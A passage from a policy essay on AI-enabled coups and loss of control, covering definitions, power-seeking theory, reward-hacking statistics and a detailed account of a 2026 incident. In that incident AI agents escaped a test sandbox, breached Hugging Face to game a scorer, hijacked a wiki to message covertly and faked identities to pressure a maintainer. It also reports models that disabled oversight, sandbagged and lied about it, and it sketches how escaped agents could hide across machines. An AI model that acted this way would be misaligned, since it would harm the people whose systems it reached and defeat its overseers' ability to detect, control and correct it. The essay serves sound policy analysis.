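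Refusal also conflicts with governability in the engineering sense, which means that people can direct a system and switch it off. A weapon that always obeys its commander is governable in this sense but ideal for a coup. Letting it refuse orders makes it harder to misuse but also harder to control. A partial solution is to let the machine refuse orders but never resist being switched off. This would not help if the commander could selectively switch off the units that refused, so the power to switch them off would need to be divided too.

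Governments may not welcome such limits. A coup is not a "lawful use" of AI, but the contract terms that the Pentagon now wants would make the government the first judge of which uses are lawful. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon a warning shot. A determined leader could also repeal many safeguards on the way to seizing power. Davidson and colleagues reply that some safeguards need several parties' consent to remove, and that leaders may never consider a coup if no easy opportunity arises. Powerful people also have a selfish reason to agree on limits early if they don't know which of them would win.

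### When the seized state still works

Lawful control of the state means that courts, legislatures and voters can correct or remove the people in charge under rules those people did not impose. A country would lose this control in an AI-enabled coup, even if the new government ran the country efficiently.

This loss is harder to recognise when a head of state removes checks one at a time, often legally, than when robots surround a parliament. Davidson and colleagues list Poland and Venezuela among the countries where checks have been removed gradually. Poland kept lawful control in the sense that voters could still remove the governing party, and it left office when they did so in 2023. Venezuela did not, because Nicolás Maduro stayed in power after the 2024 election even though tally sheets collected by the opposition showed that he had lost heavily.

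Elections may not always show whether a government has been seized. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, described to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, a future in which people still vote and grow richer, while a few oligarchs shape public opinion and make the decisions that matter. This could happen without anyone breaking the law, and it would be difficult to say when the oligarchs had taken control.

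One fairly concrete test of lawful control is whether the state's AI systems would obey the successor if a court or legislature lawfully removed the leader today. If they would keep obeying the old leader, lawful control is already lost, even if nobody has yet tried to exercise it. Past usurpers could fall when their guards and officials changed sides. A ruler who had replaced those people with loyal AI systems might never face that danger, and the country might then have no means of its own to recover.

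## How AI systems could escape human control

Nobody, not even its developers, would control an AI system that had escaped, whereas a ruler with an army of loyal machines still controls them. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener raised this worry in the early decades of computing. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, now lists loss of control among the safety incidents that developers of the most capable AI must report.

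In July 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). Whether such an event counts as a loss of control depends on how the term is defined.

### Three definitions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), has the broadest backing, since more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisers. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the term more broadly, as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

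Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), who work with Apollo Research, illustrate the difference between the European and international definitions with a coding agent that wiped a company's live database although its user had told it to change nothing. The European definition arguably covers this case because the user could not reliably direct the agent, but the international one does not because regaining control was easy.

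They propose three degrees instead. A "deviation" causes harm, but less than about $1.4 billion in losses. This figure is the threshold, adjusted for inflation, that US agencies set in 2011 for when a cyberattack on data becomes a national event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is total and permanent, as in human extinction.

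Stix and her co-authors reviewed 130 works to find out what researchers mean by the term, and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the cost. Four of the 12 end in extinction, two in pandemics and two in failures of critical infrastructure. The other four involve a war, a cyber incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people. The estimated costs range from $30 billion to $550 trillion, which is too high for any of the 12 to count as a mere deviation.

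Cost is a crude measure, however. A single estimate combines an event's severity and duration, so the scale cannot distinguish a brief disaster from a mild problem that never ends. Cost is also a poor guide to governability. Hurricane Katrina did far more than $1.4 billion of damage, but the United States remained governable.

A third definition starts from people instead of machines. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must also need some action. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it happens anyway. Control in this sense has four requirements:

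- People can set goals and change them.
- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which the paper calls "requisite variety".
- The parts of the organisation pursue compatible goals.

People can lose control under this definition without any AI gaining it. A court that cannot keep up with AI-written filings has lost some control over its work, even if every chatbot involved did exactly what its user asked. The definition suits governments because sensing, deciding and intervening closely match the state's functions of seeing, deciding and enforcing. But it is very broad, and almost any organisation sometimes fails to meet it. Chin and colleagues treat control as a matter of degree, and insist on specifying who has lost it and at what level.

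The three definitions classify the same events differently:

| Event | International definition | Three degrees | Goals definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database against instructions | Not a loss of control | Deviation | A loss for the company, at a low level |
| AI-written filings swamp a court | Not a loss of control | Not covered | A loss for the court |
| An agent copies itself widely, and removing it costs billions | Loss of control | Bounded | A loss for those whose goals it blocks |
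| Uncontrolled AI kills everyone | Loss of control | Strict | A loss for humanity |

The international definition is the most useful for judging whether an AI system has escaped, while the goals definition is better for judging whether a state can still govern. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other.

### Whether AI systems are capable of it

Bengio and colleagues set three conditions for a loss of control, all of which must be met. An AI system must have the capability to undermine human control, have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and be deployed in a way that gives it the opportunity.

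Capabilities that could help an AI system escape human control include planning over many steps, deceiving and persuading people, evading oversight, and copying itself. Another is situational awareness, the ability to use information about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested. In laboratory experiments, models that researchers told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight software and then gave false accounts of their actions. Other models scored lower than usual on ability tests after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions.

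In February 2026, Bengio and his co-authors concluded that no system could yet combine these abilities well enough to escape control. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but they lost track of longer ones. That part of the assessment is out of date, because GPT-6.2 Astra typically worked unaided for 15 hours to take over the AI Security Institute's hardened test network.

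Copying itself and surviving is a separate problem for an AI system. In one laboratory study, a model moved what it had been told were its own files to new servers. But in tests of earlier models, agents could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require before renting out computers. An agent that can break into networks might avoid those checks by stealing computing power, so they are probably less of an obstacle than they were.

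### Why a system might resist being switched off

An AI system can have a reason to avoid shutdown even if nobody gave it the aim of surviving. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) traces most accounts of a sudden AI takeover to two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a highly intelligent system could have almost any aim. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different aims have reasons to pursue the same things, such as money, computing power and continued operation. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee. The robot has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it could not then fetch the coffee.

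Suppose that shutdown leads to one outcome, while staying on lets an AI system choose among k others. If each of the k + 1 outcomes is given a random value, independently and from the same continuous distribution, the chance that shutdown has the highest value is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% with nine alternatives and 1% with 99. Most aims generated this way favour staying on, even though survival is not part of any of them. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021).

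Critics dispute that this mathematics applies to real systems, because developers do not pick a model's aims at random. They train it on examples that include stopping when asked, and if that training works, accepting shutdown has a high value from the start. Critics also argue that an agent with a small task, such as fetching coffee, may have a reason to stay on until it finishes but gains little from acquiring a large amount of money or power.

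The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that even agents with randomly chosen desires tend to preserve those desires and keep their options open, but that they have no general tendency to acquire resources or improve themselves. He concluded that this gives at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe.

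Another gap, according to Chin, is that arguments for a sudden takeover usually treat catastrophe as the default result of superintelligence without setting out the physical steps that would lead to it. The paper's closest historical comparison is the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army removed an elected government in a day. But Chile's army already had soldiers, weapons and a chain of command, and an AI system would have to obtain some equivalent.

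The theory therefore gives a reason to look for power-seeking behaviour, especially in systems with open-ended, long-term aims, but experiments are needed to show how often such behaviour will occur.

### The evidence on propensity

A model can acquire unwanted aims in two main ways. Its developers may reward something that only approximates what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right, but not at giving right answers. A model can also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

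Both problems can produce "reward hacking", in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well without doing the task as intended. The security start-up Gray Swan launched a public tracker of this behaviour, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in early December 2026. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. The rate was 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

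Two of the strongest models in the tracker had the lowest rates of cheating, which complicates the early evidence, cited by Bengio and colleagues, that more capable systems are more likely to exploit mistakes in their rewards. Developers can apparently reduce cheating a great deal. However, a model might also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and the tracker's rates alone cannot rule this out.

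Agents can also learn to cheat from one another. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Vaid registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the striking results. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the cheating carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

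Cheating on a task is weak evidence that a system would seek power. An agent that alters a test so that its faulty code passes may be pursuing only a good score, and it may stop when its user tells it to. An agent would provide stronger evidence if it acquired access its task did not require, kept that access after the task ended, or tried to prevent people from correcting it.

Cheating matters more for its effect on safety testing. If a model can score well on a test without the behaviour the test is meant to measure, its developer may release it with a false picture of what it can do. Vaid's results also suggest that checking agents one at a time may miss how they behave in a group.

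In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026), Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions in training would affect future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. This resembles the tendency to preserve desires that Gallow derived, though reasoning about future training is still far from evading human control.

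### Rare behaviour in millions of runs

Even a very rare behaviour is likely to appear somewhere if enough copies of a model are at work. Suppose that the chance of an agent trying to escape is one in a million per run, and that runs are independent. The chance of at least one attempt in a million runs is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

If an AI system had a one-in-a-million chance of trying to escape human control on each run, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 10% after 100,000 runs and 95% after three million. Tests before release would probably miss the problem, because a developer who ran 10,000 trials would have a 99% chance of seeing no attempt.

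Real runs are not independent, because copies share the same training and, in Vaid's experiments, influenced one another. Suppose instead that 99 model versions in 100 never try to escape, while the remaining one tries once in 10,000 runs. The average rate is still one in a million. A million runs of a randomly chosen version would have only a 1% chance of producing any attempts, but if there were any, there would be about 100. Clustering therefore makes incidents less frequent, but each one is much harder to handle.

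Escape attempts can also fail. If defenders stop all but one attempt in 1,000, the chance of a successful escape in the independent example falls from 63% to about 0.1%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented for illustration. Nobody has measured the true rate, which surely differs between models and tasks.

### How people supply the opportunity

The third condition is mostly under human control. Bengio and colleagues divide it into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what its operators authorise it to do. An agent with administrator rights at a cloud company could create new servers for itself, whereas a shop's customer-service chatbot usually cannot.

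Stix and colleagues concentrate on these outside factors because researchers can measure them more easily than a model's tendencies. They recommend giving each system only the tools and permissions its task requires, an old computer security rule called least privilege. Before connecting an agent to a power station, for example, an operator would list every action the connection makes possible, including those nobody intends to use. However, tightly restricted agents need more human help and do less work, so competing companies and armies have a reason to loosen the limits.

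Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) predicts that these pressures will eventually lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough ability and access that a single fault could cause a bounded or strict loss of control. People might grant the access deliberately, or the system might obtain it by exploiting security flaws. The fault could be misalignment, but an ordinary malfunction could also be enough, as it can be in a nuclear plant.

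The report says society would very likely face such a threat at some point, but this depends on how the risk changes over time. A constant risk of 1% a year adds up to 63% over a century. If better safeguards halved that risk each year, the total would never exceed about 2%. Apollo's comparison with repeatedly rolling dice is a good reason to keep improving safeguards, but it does not show that they must fail.

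### From an escaped system to a state that cannot govern

An escaped AI system could leave a government unharmed. An agent that hid on neglected servers and mined cryptocurrency would cost the servers' owners money, but the state would still tax, police and make decisions. Four more things would have to happen before the state lost governability.

To escape human control, an AI system would have to keep running where its operator could not reach it. A developer can switch off a model on its own computers, but copies elsewhere are harder to remove, particularly if they can move when somebody finds them.

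Advanced AI models need expensive chips and a lot of electricity, so a system trying to escape human control would have to steal, rent or earn access to them. Some people might help it. Bengio and colleagues note that someone could deliberately direct an AI to undermine human control, out of malice or a belief that humans should have less control over AI. Growing emotional attachment to AI systems could also lead some users to remove restrictions.

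The system would have to disrupt something that governing depends on, such as payments, electricity, communications or the government's own computers, as part of its aim or as a side effect. The disruption would have to be worse than Costa Rica's in 2022, when the country remained governable through about two months without its tax and customs platforms.

**Failed shutdown.** A government can restore a tax system from backups, but an AI agent that is still in the network can break in again. The state might then be unable to recover with its own staff and money. Cutting the network's connections could stop the agent, but it could also stop the payments the government is trying to protect. One expert surveyed in an MIT-led study expected people to become so dependent on millions of interacting agents that they could no longer just turn them off. Such dependence is partly a case of gradual disempowerment,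 in which people lose influence as they hand more work to AI.

Skill at breaking into computers helps with all four steps, so recent progress in hacking matters to loss of control as well as to crime. But better hacking skills do not give a system a motive, and a system that spread quietly would gain little by attacking a state that had not noticed it.

### When a state's own weapon escapes

Military software could be dangerous without developing harmful goals of its own, because its makers would build it to damage infrastructure. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) describe AI agents that plan and carry out cyber operations without human direction. When they wrote, there was no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

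They give two reasons why states would want such weapons. Threatening an enemy's electricity, fuel and water is a cheap way to put pressure on it. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", which would retaliate even if an attack had killed the country's leaders or cut them off. Fear of falling behind could then lead governments to deploy the agents before testing them fully.

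A dead hand conflicts with the military principle that AI should be governable. It has to work when its government cannot communicate with it, so it cannot depend on that government's permission to continue. If it starts by mistake, the same design may prevent its owners from calling it off.

Unlike a runaway drone, software does not need to be resupplied with fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar argue that an escaped agent could copy itself, divide its model among machines in different countries and store the same data in several places. If defenders removed some of the machines, the others could replace them. Defenders could not be sure the agent was gone until they had found every piece.

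Ordinary malware has already spread beyond its makers' intended targets. In June 2017 NotPetya, which the United States and Britain attributed to the Russian military, spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world, including Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. A month earlier, the WannaCry worm had spread using an attack tool stolen from the US National Security Agency. Together they did more than $14 billion of damage. Neither could adapt, and a researcher greatly slowed WannaCry by registering a web address the worm checked before running. An AI agent might notice such a weakness and remove it.

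Dubber and Lazar answer three objections:

- **Autonomous agents are too fragile.** They reply that computer networks follow well-specified rules, so an agent faces fewer ambiguities there than on a battlefield. Progress since 2025 has strengthened this reply, because directing a whole operation was the ability they considered least mature.
- **Large models would be easy to notice.** They point out that thieves have taken hundreds of gigabytes from big companies without prompt detection. An agent could also place its full model on a few powerful machines and only small programs elsewhere.
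- **States could ban such weapons.** They doubt that inspectors could verify a ban, since revealing the flaws that a cyber weapon exploits makes it useless. Code also leaks more easily than uranium.

Their reply about detection is the least convincing. They concede that it is difficult to run a model split across computers with slow, unreliable connections, and expect engineers to need a few more years. Stealing a large file once is also easier than using someone's expensive chips every day without the owner noticing the bill or the heat. A small agent could hide more easily but would probably be less capable.

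The same remedies apply however this question is settled. Governments can keep such agents away from proxy groups, divide infrastructure networks into separate parts, and preserve manual controls and paper records. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is also safer from criminals and foreign armies.

### What experts expect

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent survey comparing different AI risks. An MIT-led team questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. The team used the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and reasons and can then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance of catastrophe within five years both if governments and companies continued as before and if they adopted practical, cost-effective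 safeguards.

| Risk | As before | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misaligned AI | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* observes that most established systems for managing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. A catastrophe here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to things such as democracy, so the chance of one is not an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI. For example, an AI-assisted crime wave could reach the financial threshold even if every AI system obeyed its operator.

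The scale also misses some losses of governability. MIT FutureTech defines a breakdown of democratic institutions followed by an authoritarian takeover as "severe", and as "catastrophic" only when democracy collapses worldwide or the authoritarian rule is locked in. One country could therefore become ungovernable without counting towards the percentages.

The estimates may also be too high. The experts rated only risks in their own fields, where they may be most worried, and some had volunteered for the survey. They gave all 24 risks, including AI that works less accurately for some social groups than for others, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe even with safeguards. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme events than forecasters with good records do. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe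 by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, though some tournaments used a far stricter threshold, such as 800 million deaths.

The experts' ranking is more informative than their percentages. Misalignment was a serious concern but not the leading one, and they expected ordinary safeguards to nearly halve the risk. They disagreed sharply about its worst outcomes, which have no historical base rate. One predicted that agents able to do 40 to 80 hours of human work would make sustained attacks on infrastructure possible by 2030. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller failures, such as economic damage from software that optimizes too narrowly for profit or attention.

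### The sceptics' case

Some researchers think the idea of AI escaping control misdescribes the technology. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare large models with writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use information that other people have produced. A library contains more knowledge than any of its readers but has no goals. On this view, the important questions are who runs the technology, who profits and how it changes society.

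The comparison usefully corrects stories in which greater intelligence automatically brings ambition. It fits a chatbot that answers questions, but it is less apt for an agent that works towards a result for hours and tries another route when one fails. A participant in the Delphi study made a similar point about the deleted database. The agent was following a step in its own plan that conflicted with what people wanted, whether or not it had desires in a human sense. Governments have often struggled to control markets and bureaucracies, which have no desires.

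Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more practical objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish a system's abilities from its power, meaning its access to things that matter. They argue that organisations adopt new technology slowly and normally require it to perform well on minor tasks before trusting it with major ones, so a system that pursued its aims recklessly would reveal this long before anyone put it in charge of a power grid.

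This is a strong argument against a takeover that comes without warning. It is weaker when competition shortens the trial period or when a model can distinguish a trial from real use. It also depends on AI systems having only the access people give them, but the model that breached Hugging Face gained access nobody had given it.

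## What governments could see and do when AI agents escaped in 2026

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of how well some of its models could hack, the AI agents left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. Governments learned of it from the companies involved.

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed an attack of about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages, and 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). They ran commands on dozens of servers and obtained what OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road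 ahead* (2026) calls "limited private data". They also used four accounts on four other online services.

The agents did all this to try to pass a test. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents could already produce answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. OpenAI had first thought the agents were after the answers. The attack did not improve the agents' scores, because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

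OpenAI locked away the internal research model that had led the attack and paused part of the training of its next models. The case does not meet the international definition of loss of control, because regaining control was not extremely costly. The Institute for Security and Technology places it at Level 2 on a scale that goes up to 5.

### Agents on government websites

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also read public information on two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, and data from the Census Bureau. The company found no use of SEC passwords, no access to private information and no changes to the data, according to *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026). Reading a public page is not an intrusion, even if nobody told the agent to visit the site.

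The research lab Transluce found conduct that came closer to one. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents made to an Education Department website on 17 June. At least one was a crude, failed attempt to get past the site's normal filters. The agents appear to have been looking up school statistics for a question in a Google test of research skills, so they probably weren't told to hack anything.

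A second site, run by Library and Archives Canada, received 899 requests on 28 May and 9 June, mostly about divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attacks, which apparently failed. Canada saw no sign that anyone had compromised its systems, according to Reuters' *AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, research firm says* (2026).

Some activity fell between these attempts and ordinary reading. Agents probed sites belonging to the White House, several federal departments and five US states, sometimes breaking the sites' rules of use. Cable and colleagues found no case of agents reaching non-public information.

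The origin of some of the agents is also uncertain. More than 10,000 of the requests to the Education Department carried a label beginning "oai", which suggests they came from OpenAI but does not prove it. Transluce does not confidently attribute the Canadian attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics were similar.

These visits did not stop any government function, but they show how little governments could see. Transluce told the Education Department about the June attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. The department then checked and found no effect on its website or databases. In August, two months after both failed attempts, former officials had warned that AI agents might intrude on government systems unintentionally, as DiMolfetta (2026) notes in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*.

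Agents run by the UK government also took unsanctioned actions. On 4 August its AI Security Institute reported 17 such actions in its hacking tests, 15 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented online identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no evidence of harm.

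### Who knew what, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Opened an incident after agents caused an outage, but did not grasp what it meant |
| 11–13 July | Nobody at OpenAI | The attack on Hugging Face reached its height |
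| 16 July | Hugging Face | Announced that it had stopped an intrusion by an AI agent, without knowing whose it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| 20 July | OpenAI | Traced the attack to its own agents, a day after an internal alert |
| 21 July | The public | Learned from OpenAI that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | The public | Received OpenAI's full report and the outside investigators' findings |

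Hugging Face, the victim of the intrusion, reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI from 15 state attorneys general (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). OpenAI has said that it also contacted law enforcement.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. When the company later tried the current version on the records, it found that this version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

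Outsiders then investigated on OpenAI's terms. Two METR employees and one Redwood researcher worked at the company's offices for six days, according to METR (2026). Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that OpenAI set the period to be investigated as 7 to 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that the investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked.

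Within those limits, the team had good access. It received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report marks. But three people could not read everything in six days, so they relied heavily on AI models to sort the material, including one that had taken part in the attack, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. They do not believe that model deceived them, but they cannot confirm this. The findings are therefore good evidence of what the agents did in one week of July, but they provide almost none about what OpenAI's managers knew or should have done.

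### The power to be told

A government first needs to hear about an escape. Four laws could in principle require a company to report one, though two were not yet in force.

| Law | Main duties | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | In force since January 2026, but the harm was too small |
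| EU AI Act | Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | In force, but its application was doubtful and the Commission could not yet impose fines |
| New York's RAISE Act | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Not in force until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Undergo independent audits every year from 2028, among other duties | Not in force until the start of 2027 |

Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury (Mayer Brown, 2025). Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer counts too, unless it does so in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's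 Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports of these incidents, said the hack "did not meet the threshold".

In 2025 the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, listed "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" among the incidents that companies would have to report. The emergency office replies that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It has a point, since models cheat on tests constantly, and an office that received a report of each case would soon be backlogged like the courts. But a threshold based on injury excludes almost every early warning. A government would want to hear about agents that break into another company, even if they hurt nobody, before a worse case occurs.

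Another weakness is that the deadline runs from when the developer discovers the incident. If 20 July counted as the discovery date, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to tell California, two weeks after it told the public. If the deadline had run from late May, when staff first saw the agents' behaviour, the report would have been due by mid-June, about a month before the breach. New York's 72-hour deadline will shorten the wait but will not help if a company fails to notice an incident.

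In Europe, the duty to report depends on whether a model is on the market. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a product's release, and OpenAI never released the model that led the attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology firms, argues that OpenAI has reporting duties because that model is available in Europe. No court appears to have settled the question.

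A different incident did produce a European report. OpenAI agents took over a disused German-language wiki for two months and made about 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the European Commission has received the company's account but will not say when. The date matters because the law requires reports "without undue delay", and OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks before they said anything publicly. A voluntary European code that OpenAI has signed sets firmer deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 for serious harm to people, property or the environment. It is unclear which deadline, if either, applies to the wiki hijacking, since nobody lost anything.

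### Inspecting, halting and punishing

No American regulator had the right to enter OpenAI and examine its models in July. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual outside audits. Officials instead relied on general powers. A House subcommittee on cybersecurity asked OpenAI for a briefing, and members of Congress demanded records with little success. California's attorney general opened an investigation, and on 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, which, unlike a letter, is legally enforceable.

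The European Commission's AI Office acquired stronger powers on 2 August, days after the disclosure. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, though TNW reports that the unit responsible has only 36 people. Illinois will be the first American state to require independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028, well over a year after the incident. At the present pace, developers will have released several generations of models by then.

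**Halting.** On 3 August, the 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to stop all tests of this kind until it showed that it could run them safely. They would have had to persuade a court to enforce that demand. The pause in training was OpenAI's own decision. SB 1047 would have required developers to maintain a kill switch, but SB 53 does not require one.

Even with a legal power to halt the agents, governments would probably have acted too late. The agents spent only a few days inside Hugging Face, and no official could have ordered a stop before somebody knew whose agents they were. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. Governments rarely obtain a court order that fast. A more realistic role for the state is to require companies to have such a procedure and to test it.

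Only California's attorney general can enforce SB 53, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation (McGuireWoods, 2025). The hack was not reportable, so keeping quiet about it would not have broken the reporting rule. New York's law also caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, and it covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). For the smallest company covered, that is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it has had this power only since August.

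Criminal law is poorly suited to this case. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, Americans would call it espionage and expect an indictment (KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*). But the main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and no person at OpenAI seems to have intended this. Fortunato (2026) argues in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* that the problem is wider, because liability law requires an actor, an action and a harm, whereas here the cause lay in thousands of exchanges among agents. That goes a little too far for this case, since one company ran all the agents and a court could still ask whether it had been careless.

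ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face, the victim, negotiated with OpenAI itself. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, met OpenAI's executives and asked for full publication of the details and $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences. A small firm or town council in the same position would have had much less to bargain with.

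### Recalling a model

A recall works when the maker can reach every copy. American regulators were able to make Tesla withdraw its rolling-stop software because the company could update the cars remotely. OpenAI could likewise lock away its research model because the model ran on the company's own computers. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and a developer that refuses can be fined. SB 53 grants no such power.

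None of this affects the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and nobody keeps a list of who has one. A government could order websites to remove the files, which would slow new downloads, but existing copies would keep running and people could share them.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. Moonshot published the model's files on 4 November, and by 3 December it was the leading open-weight model on one independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). If someone found a dangerous flaw in the model now, Moonshot could release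 a corrected version but could not make anyone switch to it.

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs warn that removing the models later would take years. They recommend keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building American open models to compete with them.

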